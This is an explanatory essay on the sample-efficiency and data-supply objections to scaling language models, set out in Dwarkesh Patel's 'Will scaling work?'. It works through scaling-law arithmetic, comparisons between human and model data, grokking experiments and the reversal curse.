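# The sample-inefficiency objection to scaling in Dwarkesh Patel's "Will scaling work?"

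## What does the essay argue?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text (a token is, on average, slightly shorter than a word). AI companies have improved these models largely by scaling, which means training networks with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on more text, using more computation. People disagree about whether scaling can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. One objection concerns sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People learn to reason from what they hear and read in one lifetime, while models train on vastly more text than any person could read and, according to the objection, still end up less capable.

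Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, discussed this objection in *Will scaling work?*, an essay published on 26 December 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model at the time. Most of the essay is a debate between two invented characters, a Skeptic and a Believer, and Patel speaks in his own voice only at the end.

### The Skeptic's case

The Skeptic complains both that models learn badly from the data they get and that there will soon be no more data to give them. The essay moves freely between these complaints, but they are separate arguments. The one about learning goes roughly like this:

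1. A leading model trains on about as much data as a person would take in over 20,000 years.
2. After all that, it still reasons poorly.
3. So it is not generalizing, that is, succeeding on cases that differ from those in its training data. It has mostly memorized.
4. If 20,000 years' worth of data is not enough, 2,000,000,000 years' worth may not be enough either.

The Skeptic infers a failure to generalize from poor reasoning. This assumes, though the Skeptic doesn't say so, that a learner that did generalize would have got much further on that much data. The last step is more an analogy than a deduction. The Skeptic says that no amount of jet fuel will get an airplane to the moon.

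The 20,000-year figure predates the essay. Business Today reported in *Humans get a lot smarter than that* (2023) that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said a person would need 20,000 years to read the text that current models train on. LeCun also complained that models trained on "A is B" still failed to infer that B is A. The essay's Skeptic gives the example of a model that can identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but can't identify him as her son. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. The experiments in *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* isolated it by training a model further on invented facts of the form "name is description" and then prompting it with the description. The model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

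The Skeptic thinks the tests behind the impressive scores of the time measured the wrong thing. Many questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, can be answered with a quick web search (one of the Skeptic's examples is who was president when Bill Clinton was born). On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can complete real changes to software projects on its own, GPT-4 completed only 1.7% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude 2 only 4.8%. The Skeptic also sees signs of a plateau, since Google's Gemini Ultra scored about the same as GPT-4 despite using an estimated five times the compute.

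The complaint about supply has its own steps:

5. High-quality text will run out in 2024.
6. An AI that can write a scientific paper, which is the least it would need to automate AI research, takes about 1e35 FLOP to train. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and 1e35 is a one followed by 35 zeros.
7. That much compute calls for five orders of magnitude more data than seems to exist. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the shortfall is a factor of 100,000.
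8. More efficient algorithms, training on images and video, and repeated passes over the same text would each help once. The demand for data grows exponentially.
9. Only synthetic data, which models themselves produce, could fill the gap, and nobody has shown that it can.

The point at which training needs more useful human-written text than is available is now called the data wall. The Skeptic worries that people hear "five orders of magnitude" as "five times" and conclude that a couple of twofold improvements will close the gap. The Skeptic argues that a new network design won't close it either, because it would have to improve sample efficiency by more than the transformer, the design behind current language models, improved on the LSTM, its predecessor from the 1990s. That earlier improvement took the field more than twenty years.

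The remaining option is synthetic data, particularly self-play, in which a model generates its own attempts at a task and learns from the good ones. The Skeptic sees two obstacles. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could learn from its own games because each game had a winner, but a new piece of reasoning has no such clear result. Searching through possible lines of thought would also take a great deal of compute, on top of the nine orders of magnitude that, by the Skeptic's count, already separate the largest models from 1e35 FLOP. The Skeptic is no more hopeful about reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and is trained towards the attempts that score well. RL had so far brought out abilities a model already had, and no one had shown that it could add new ones.

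The two objections are in slight tension. The objection about data supply is based on the scaling trend, which implies that a bigger model with enough text would be able to write a scientific paper. The objection about learning is a reason to doubt that implication. A reader can accept either objection without the other.

### Where the numbers come from

Patel's footnote describes 1e35 FLOP as the compute needed to scale up a current model until it could write a manuscript-length text indistinguishable from a person's. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) had proposed this measure ten months earlier at the research institute Epoch, in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, calling it the "Direct Approach". Their work is the likely source, since Patel thanks both of them at the end of the essay.

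Their method starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives a model's loss as a function of its size and its data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants, and E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. Barnett and Besiroglu interpret E as the inherent unpredictability of human writing. On this interpretation, a model's loss above E measures how far its text departs, token by token, from text that people write. The smaller this excess, the more text a judge has to read to be, for example, 90% sure that a model wrote it. If the excess is halved, an ideal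 judge needs twice as many tokens.

Human judges are slower than ideal ones, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens an ideal judge would need to read by a "slowdown factor". Nobody had measured this factor. The median guess in an internal poll for Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* was 53. The same page gives the length of a typical scientific paper as 5,600 tokens. With a slowdown of 50, a model whose writing passes for human over a whole paper only has to fool an ideal judge for 112 tokens. That requirement determines the permissible excess loss, and the scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach it.

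The answer depends heavily on the guesses. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a blog post explaining the method, Barnett gave 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP as a central estimate with 2022 algorithms, and 1e40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. The Skeptic's figure is the top of the central range. Convergence Analysis, in *Now this is forecasting*, tried other plausible values for the slowdown factor and the required length, and found that the median date for transformative AI could move a few decades later. The Skeptic says that "we'll need" 1e35, but Barnett and Besiroglu offer their results as an upper bound, because there may be ways to automate science that take less compute than imitating scientists' prose until no one can tell the difference.

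The step from compute to data rests on another result from Hoffmann and colleagues. They studied how best to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text, and found that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla's proportions became a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats as calibrated from real training runs rather than derived exactly from the formula.

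Patel does not print the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct:

- compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- tokens ≈ 20 × parameters
- therefore compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

Training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens works out to 5.9e23 FLOP, close to the 5.76e23 budget that Hoffmann and colleagues report. By the same calculation, 1e35 FLOP would train a model with about 29 quadrillion parameters on about 5.8e17 tokens (the square root of 1e35/0.3). If that is 100,000 times more text than exists, the usable stock must be about 5.8 trillion tokens.

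The Skeptic's implied stock of high-quality text is close to the estimates of the day. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated the stock (books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, filtered web pages) at 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion, and expected training to exhaust it before 2026. At three words to every four tokens, 9 trillion words make 12 trillion tokens. The Skeptic's implied stock is half that, just below the bottom of the range, but this discrepancy is small in an argument about factors of 100,000. The extrapolation is a bigger source of doubt. In one of the three fits by Hoffmann and colleagues, data accounts for slightly more than half of the growth in compute, and over the eleven orders of magnitude between Chinchilla and 1e35 FLOP that slight difference multiplies the tokens required several times.

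Patel concedes in a footnote that developers can make up for a slight shortage of data by training a larger model on less text, but not for a shortage of five orders of magnitude.

### The Believer's replies

In a footnote, the Believer agrees that models are sample inefficient, since GPT-4 sees far more data than a person does between birth and adulthood and is still "far dumber than us". But he disputes that this counts against scaling.

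The Believer first answers that the comparison counts all the training data as useful, when most of it is "irrelevant e-commerce junk". Models are also trained to predict the next token, which has little to do with the work people want from them. Even so, he estimates that this method produced GPT-4 for 0.03% of Microsoft's yearly revenue. He would find it astonishing, and hardly a reason for pessimism, if the size of the internet were all that kept such a crude method from producing a human-level mind.

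The footnote adds that people do not start from nothing. The human genome carries a small, compressed residue of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which drew on far more data than GPT-4 has ever seen. In effect the Believer treats evolution as our pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. A fair count of human data would then have to include more than one lifetime. (How large the gap is, on any way of counting, is a question the essay leaves at the 20,000 years.)

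The Believer explains how training on synthetic data could work. RL is hopeless while a model never succeeds at a task, because there is nothing to reward. Once the model completes a long proof or a 500-line code change one time in a hundred, training can reward that success. The success rate climbs to ten in a hundred, then ninety, and the developers move on to 1,000-line changes. This works as long as the model is better at evaluating reasoning than at producing it, even if it judges its own work imperfectly. The Believer thinks GPT-4 already met this condition, since it seemed better at explaining what was wrong with an answer than at finding the right one. He compares the process to human evolution after the arrival of language, when brains adapted to understand what other people were saying.

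The Believer explains the lack of public evidence that self-play works by pointing out that GPT-4 had been out for eight months and other labs had only just caught up with it. He says almost all the researchers he talked to at the big companies were confident about self-play but would not say why. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Patel in an interview that data would probably not be a blocker, but he also declined to give details. The Skeptic calls these assurances "vibes" from people with a financial or emotional interest in the outcome.

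The Believer also points out that performance had improved steadily over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and that OpenAI had predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The Believer asks why this trend would break between mediocre and advanced reasoning. Training on code also made models better at reasoning in ordinary language, which the Believer takes as a sign that they extract general structure from their training data.

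In an appendix, the pro-scaling side suggests that larger models will "naturally develop more efficient meta-learning methods", meaning that they will get better at learning itself. Readers usually take this to mean in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the text in its prompt with no change to its parameters, though the essay never uses that term. The appendix instead discusses grokking, a sudden move from memorizing the training examples to generalizing, long after the model has fitted them. On this view, training on sufficiently varied data favours the most general solutions, and learning by insight will eventually follow.

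The Skeptic remains unconvinced, arguing that a child who is told that the sun is at the center of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently. A model with no astronomy in its training could not do the same after reading Copernicus once. It would have to encounter the idea many times in many contexts, because training makes very small adjustments to the model, and the Skeptic doesn't see how these could ever add up to a sudden change in understanding.

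### Patel's verdict

Speaking for himself, Patel tentatively gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040. He gave a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right, in which case large language models, and anything roughly like them, would not reach AGI. These figures add up to 100%, so they leave out the possibility that scaling works but takes until 2050.

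Patel thought it "pretty clear" that some amount of scaling would produce transformative AI, because a model that reached the irreducible loss E would be smart enough to automate most cognitive labor, including the labor of building smarter models. He was unsure whether anyone could get near that loss in practice, and he agreed with the Skeptic that models would never come close if self-play and synthetic data did not work. The laboratories were publishing little of their research, and he assumed that whatever he did not know would shorten his timelines.

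## How much more data do models need than people, and why?

### The size of the gap

The 2023 essay never converted LeCun's 20,000 years into an amount of text. Patel made his own count in June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 50,000 times the person's total for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and a million times for one trained on 200 trillion. Patel calls the ratio "close to a million fold", which is near the top of his own range.

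His rate can also be used to check the older figure. Over a 16-hour day, 2,000 words an hour comes to 11.7 million words a year, so 20,000 years is about 230 billion words, or 310 billion tokens, close to the 300 billion on which OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020. LeCun was talking about reading, which is faster. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 20,000 years would cover about 1.2 trillion tokens, which is closer to Chinchilla's training data. Either way, the figure is far too low for later models, so the Skeptic, if anything, understated the gap. Alibaba trained Qwen 3, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, which would take a person 2.3 million years at Patel's rate.

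These ratios compare how much data each learner takes in, but they would measure sample efficiency only if models and people ended up with the same abilities, which they don't. A frontier model can discuss organic chemistry in dozens of languages but fails at some things that adults find easy. Nobody knows how many tokens a model would need to match one ordinary adult's abilities without exceeding them. Driving is a closer comparison because people and self-driving systems learn roughly the same skill. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least three or four orders of magnitude more data than the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday experience.

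### Evolution

In 2023, the Believer explained the gap by saying that evolution did our pretraining for us, but Patel now rejects this. By his count, the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, so the genome has no room for anything like a pretrained network. (He allows a full byte for each of the genome's three billion letters. Two bits are enough to encode four different letters, so the total is nearer 750 megabytes, which strengthens his argument.) Patel thinks evolution more likely found good hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training starts, and good loss functions, the quantities training tries to reduce. The equivalent of adjusting the parameters would then happen within a lifetime, as the brain forms its connections. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website,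 similarly argues that our DNA more likely gives us a capacity for learning language than a store of linguistic information.

I think this argument counts against the idea that evolution gave people stored knowledge, but not against the idea that it gave them good assumptions, because an assumption can be very short and still save a lot of data. Convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, apply the same detectors at every position in a picture. This takes only a few lines of code to specify, and it means the network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. A genome could hold many assumptions of this kind. But someone who explains the gap this way is saying that people have a better learning algorithm, and the Skeptic would agree.

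### The senses

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that counting input from all the senses would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would shrink the gap to about a thousandfold.

The comparison depends heavily on how one converts sight into tokens. By a common estimate, the retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, a person would receive some 470 terabytes this way, more than six times the size of Qwen 3's training text at two bytes a token. But most of what we see at any moment repeats what we saw a moment earlier, so the raw count greatly overstates how much there is to learn from.

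Patel replies that blind and deaf people miss much of this sensory data and are just as intelligent as everyone else. People born blind are the better example, because vision supplies nearly all of the data in the sensory stream. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That claim is more doubtful, since a child of signing parents may see about as much conversation as a hearing child hears.

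The reply shows that people can do without most of the sensory data, but not that they could do without all of it. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears other people, and may learn by touch much of what other children learn by sight. Perhaps a modest amount of physical experience makes words far easier to learn from. No one has grown up with only text to learn from, so the human evidence can't settle whether it does.

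### Prior knowledge

Adults also bring expectations from past experience to a new task. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much these expectations help. They built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders, crosses platforms, avoids spikes and an enemy, and brings a key to a door. Then they redrew the game in several ways without changing its structure or shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version for up to 30 minutes, with no information about the goal.

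| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
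| All object cues masked at once | 20 | 40 |

In the hardest version, people explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the level. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

Disguising a game's graphics doesn't slow down a learner that has no expectations about them. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with ordinary graphics and 6,500 with disguised graphics. An RL agent, chosen because it seeks out novelty, needed about 4 million in both cases. In further tests, the agent slowed down only when things that behaved alike stopped looking alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption of visual similarity.

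Prior knowledge matters a lot, but the part this experiment measured is small compared with the gap between people and machines. In the smaller game, the agent needed about 1,300 times as many key presses as people did, and disguising the graphics only reduced this ratio to about 600. In the larger game, people took 11 times as long when every object cue was masked. That game was too hard for the RL agents of the day, so there is no machine score. The full contribution of prior knowledge must be larger, because even these players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves you left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even they could barely finish the game, which they had played hundreds of times.

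Patel makes a different objection, that experience can't be the whole explanation because even a pretrained model needs more training than an educated adult to learn a new skill. A programmer doesn't need "100 different professors" to learn a new language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write worked examples and grading guides. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in RL may attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times.

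Patel's hundred professors are a figure of speech, and he gives no measurement to support the comparison. Repeated attempts at one problem are also practice rather than new data, and models can learn some things, such as an unfamiliar notation, from a single example in the prompt. But the experts' examples are new data, and companies would be unlikely to spend billions of dollars a year on them if pretrained models learned new skills the way adults do.

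### Brain size

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Patel puts a frontier model at roughly 5 trillion parameters, so if each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times larger. Larger models reach a given loss with less data, so perhaps people need less data simply because their networks are bigger.

Patel answers that under the Chinchilla scaling law even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed only by a factor of about 10. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is short. The law is loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose a model starts out compute-optimal, meaning that its N and D give the lowest loss its compute budget allows.

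1. Compute is proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a 1% increase in N costs a 1% decrease in D. At the optimum this trade leaves the loss unchanged, which requires α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
2. The size term A/N^α is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. Now let N grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and a smaller dataset D′ gives the original loss when B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
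4. Rearranging, D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, give a saving of 8.5 times, but they turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 245 of the original training runs from a published chart and found that the law fitted them badly with those constants, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give a saving of 7.1 times.

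A different formula doesn't change the answer much either. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the Chinchilla law is least accurate where a model is very large or very small for its data, because the law treats the effects of size and data as independent. The paper instead raises the sum of the size and data terms to the power k. This power cancels out of the derivation above (whatever minimizes the sum also minimizes the sum to the power k), so the same expression holds, and the paper's fitted constants give savings of 2.6 to 8.6 times.

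The assumption that the model starts out compute-optimal matters more. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) points out that companies tend to train small models on much more text than Chinchilla's proportions call for, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, a model of unlimited size would reach the same loss with about 170 times less text. Much of the token count for small models therefore reflects a choice to use more data so that the model can have fewer parameters. Even so, the unlimited model would need 90 billion tokens, 450 times a person's share. The largest models have less room to trade data for parameters in this way. Patel's figures of 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens are exactly in Chinchilla's proportions.

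The law may be unreliable this far outside the range it was fitted on. Hoffmann and colleagues used models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, trained on between 5 and 500 billion tokens, with each token seen essentially once. If each synapse counts as a parameter, a brain with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens has 500,000 parameters per token. The most lopsided runs in the reconstructed data had just over 2.5, about 200,000 times fewer. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five most extreme runs out of their main fit because the losses were so high. This suggests that making a model bigger without changing anything else may save even less data than the law implies. But a single pass with ordinary settings is a poor way to use scarce text, and a better procedure could follow a different curve.

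In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern conjectures that brains are extremely over-parameterized learners that make very large adjustments in response to a small but varied set of data. Such learners would perform poorly for most of their training and then generalize very well. If he is right, we can infer little from the Chinchilla law about what a network of that size could do.

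### Saving data with compute

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) directly tested how much data a better training procedure can save. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, they asked how good a model they could train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's estimate for a person.

The obvious way to get more out of limited text is to train a bigger model on it repeatedly. According to earlier work that *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* summarizes, repeating text up to about four times is nearly as good as using new text, but the benefit then falls off quickly. Eventually the model overfits: it learns the peculiarities of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

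Kim and colleagues found two remedies. The first was weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, at up to 30 times the usual strength. With this, bigger models kept getting better, and the size term shrank with an exponent of 1.02, compared with Chinchilla's 0.34, so the constants in Patel's calculation depend on how one trains. The second was ensembling, training several models separately and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard approach would with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size, the researchers estimated a 5.17-fold saving in data. They found similar savings when they repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

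They also report a larger figure, 17.5 times, for extra training in mathematics. Eight copies of a pretrained Llama model, each trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, together outscored a single copy trained on 73 billion. But the single copy used settings taken from earlier work and suited to a large dataset. On the 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes alone raised one model's average score from 30.6% to 35.8%. Some of the 17.5 therefore comes from a weak baseline.

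Work in 2026 further reduced the data needed to train a model from scratch. In Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, showed that earlier recipes for scarce data give worse results once the compute budget passes a certain point. They fixed this by adjusting the weight decay and learning rate to the size of each run and by adding ensembles. On 100 million tokens, they reached a loss below 3.20, compared with 3.35 for the best earlier recipe.

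These savings are real but small next to the gap. Multiplying Q Labs' factor of 10 by the 8.5 from unlimited size double-counts some of the benefit and still gives only 85, while the gap starts at 50,000. The experiments are also tiny by industry standards, and no one knows whether the savings would hold at trillions of tokens. They do show roughly how much current methods can learn from as many words as a person encounters. Kim and colleagues had to test their models on easy benchmarks, such as elementary science questions, because harder ones would not have been informative for models that small.

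### Does the gap dissolve?

One could accept all of this and still think that most of the gap is an illusion. On this view, the largest ratios come from comparing an experienced adult with an untrained network, or a whole brain with a model small enough to run in a car. Text was also plentiful until recently, so companies had little reason to use it efficiently. Existing methods would close the rest of the gap, particularly learned world models, which let a system predict the results of its actions and practise on those predictions. EfficientZero V2, which uses this method, played 26 Atari games for about two hours each, and its median score was above the human baseline, though it did worse than people on 11 of the games, many of which require long exploration. Such methods need less data because they use more compute on each real example. If they can close the rest of the gap, then the gap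 gives no reason to think that deep learning lacks some major ingredient, or that human-level AI will run on cheap hardware.

One reply is that imagined practice still counts as practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, played tens of millions of games against itself. Perhaps it could have learned the rules from a hundred real games and imagined the rest, but the tens of millions would still be an important fact about how it learns. People who rehearse a chess game in their heads mostly attend to nothing else, so the rehearsal replaces other experience instead of adding to it. Repeated passes over a text also count as practice. They help a company that is short of data, but they don't make its model learn more like a person. This reply would be much weaker if brains ran such simulations unconsciously and far faster than real time, which is disputed.

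The driving example supports a stronger reply, because it allows the machine the same life experience as the teenager. If the gap were only a matter of prior experience, a learning algorithm that had spent the equivalent of a childhood exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading should be able to drive after 20 hours at the wheel. No existing algorithm can do this, and if one could, Waymo and Tesla would presumably have used it, since it would have been much easier than what they did.

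The best answer I see is that the resulting model would be too big for the car. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, or one for every 3,000 synapses in the driver's brain. That may well be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why no one has trained such a driver in a datacenter, where memory is much less of a constraint.

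## Does needing so much data mean that models only memorize?

A slow learner can still learn a general rule, so the Skeptic can't conclude that models only memorize just because they need so much data. A student who needs a thousand worked examples of long division, when classmates need ten, may still end up able to divide any two numbers.

So needing so much data can't by itself show that models only memorize. The poor reasoning of 2023 models was evidence that those models did, but not that models in general do.

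### Grokking

One small experiment shows how easy it is to misjudge a model that learns slowly by testing it too early. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and 96 + 2 is 1. The researchers gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. In one run, they trained it on half of the 9,312 possible division problems and kept the other half for testing.

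Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered almost all of its training problems correctly. Until about step 100,000, it showed very little ability to solve problems it hadn't trained on, and anyone testing it then would have concluded that it had memorized the answers. Then its accuracy on those problems began to climb, and by about a million steps it was nearly perfect.

By that point the network had gone through its training problems about 110,000 times. It never received any new ones, so it needed more training on the same data. Up to a point, more training can make up for less data, and more data for less training. On a different task, when the training set contained between 25% and 30% of the possible problems, removing 1% of the training data made the network take 40–50% longer to generalize. Weight decay, the penalty that Kim and colleagues later used to get more out of scarce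 text, more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods tried.

On some tasks, the network memorized its training examples but didn't generalize. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it failed even when it trained on 95% of the cases, although the researchers stopped those runs after 100,000 steps.

Success on unseen problems is good evidence that a network has found a rule. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, went further and found the rule inside the network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs, and it grokked after about 10,000 passes through the data. From its parameters they worked out how it added two numbers a and b:

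1. The network places each number n on a circle, at the angle 2πkn/113, where k is a fixed whole number.
2. It combines the angles for a and b using standard identities, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the position of a + b. Going all the way round the circle leads back to the start, just as counting past 112 leads back to 0.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.
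4. It does this for five values of k and adds up the results. All five waves peak at the correct answer, and elsewhere they tend to cancel out.

The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead. This would not happen if the network were using a table of memorized sums.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The network developed the circle method gradually, while its accuracy on unseen problems was still low. For a time, it contained both this general method and a set of memorized answers. Accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

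### Do language models grok?

The Skeptic in Patel's essay accepts that networks grok, but objects that this is "orders of magnitude less efficient" than the insight of the child who learns about the sun. The complaint is fair, but it no longer supports the claim that models fail to generalize. The Skeptic now grants that a network can eventually reach the general idea and objects to how long this takes, which is the sample-efficiency gap again.

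It is also unclear how far grokking in toy networks applies to language models, which see most of their training text only about once. *Omnigrok* (2022) reported grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker than on arithmetic and appeared in a slightly non-standard setup. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer with 10.6 million parameters, trained on addition and subtraction for 1.5 million steps, got about 98% of familiar problems right but none of the 40 held-out problems that combined 5 and 7. This was a single run, and leaving out one particular combination may be a harder test than leaving out problems at random.

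The most direct evidence on language models comes from Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. They studied ten snapshots from the pretraining of OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a training passage as memorized once the model's loss on it had settled at a low level, and they matched groups of these passages with benchmark questions on similar material. In the groups they plotted, all from mathematics, accuracy on the questions jumped well after the loss on the passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for harder material.

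OLMoE contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each piece of text. As training continued, it used increasingly similar combinations of experts for different passages. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift from handling each passage separately to using shared methods.

The resemblance to the arithmetic experiments is loose, though. Low loss is a doubtful sign of memorization, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that has seen a passage at most once may predict it well by having already learned something general. The researchers also concentrated on questions that the model eventually answered consistently, which guaranteed some improvement. Their finding is therefore only that the improvement came late, in one model.

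In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (June 2026), Gwern proposes inducing grokking in a language model. He would train a network of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on only about 100 million words of text, chosen to be as varied as possible. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, would swing repeatedly between high and low. Gwern hopes the large adjustments would move the network away from solutions based on memorized details, and the small ones would let it settle into better solutions.

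Gwern calls the proposal speculative, and nobody has tested it at the scale he has in mind. He says there is essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters. He suggests trying it on arithmetic first and looking only at the hardest problems, because a model with many memorized answers could score better on average for a long time.

### Learning from the prompt

Language models also learn in context, from the text in the prompt. This learning is lost once the prompt is gone, while what a model learns in training is stored in its parameters and is still there the next time someone uses it.

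The Skeptic's Tom Cruise example, the reversal curse, is a failure of learning by training. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023), the study of invented facts described earlier, also tested GPT-4 on real facts about 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given the names of those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

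Some of these failures may have come from training GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals, so the invented facts are a cleaner test. After fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) on sentences that put the description before the name, GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. It never could after fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first. Using larger models, paraphrasing the facts and adding examples of facts stated in both orders did not help. However, GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that appears in its prompt.

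Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two kinds of learning by either fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts or putting the facts in its prompt. When the facts were about the imaginary celebrities from Berglund's experiment, the model reversed nearly all of them when they were in the prompt but almost none after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it always chose names it had learned to produce during training.

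The difference was smaller on some other material. When the facts described a connected set of categories and their properties, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts supported the same answer. When the training data contained only one fact about a category, the model did poorly at drawing further conclusions about it, even with the data in the prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to make fine-tuning generalize more flexibly. They put the facts in the prompt, had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data, which meant using more training text for each fact. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as it had with the facts in its prompt, and better on some tests.

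Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after ordinary pretraining on trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order. Their remedy is to train on each text both forwards and backwards, without reversing the words within names.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied another remedy, training models to fill in missing words. This worked only if the model had to predict the relevant name during training. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions separately, with little sign of a single fact it could use either way.

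The reversal curse therefore supports part of the Skeptic's case, because training can store a fact so narrowly that the model can't use it in an obvious way. But these models can reverse a new fact when it is in their prompt, which a model that only memorized couldn't do. People seem able to both retain a new fact and reverse it. Someone who hears that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can name either person when asked about the other, and may still be able to a month later.

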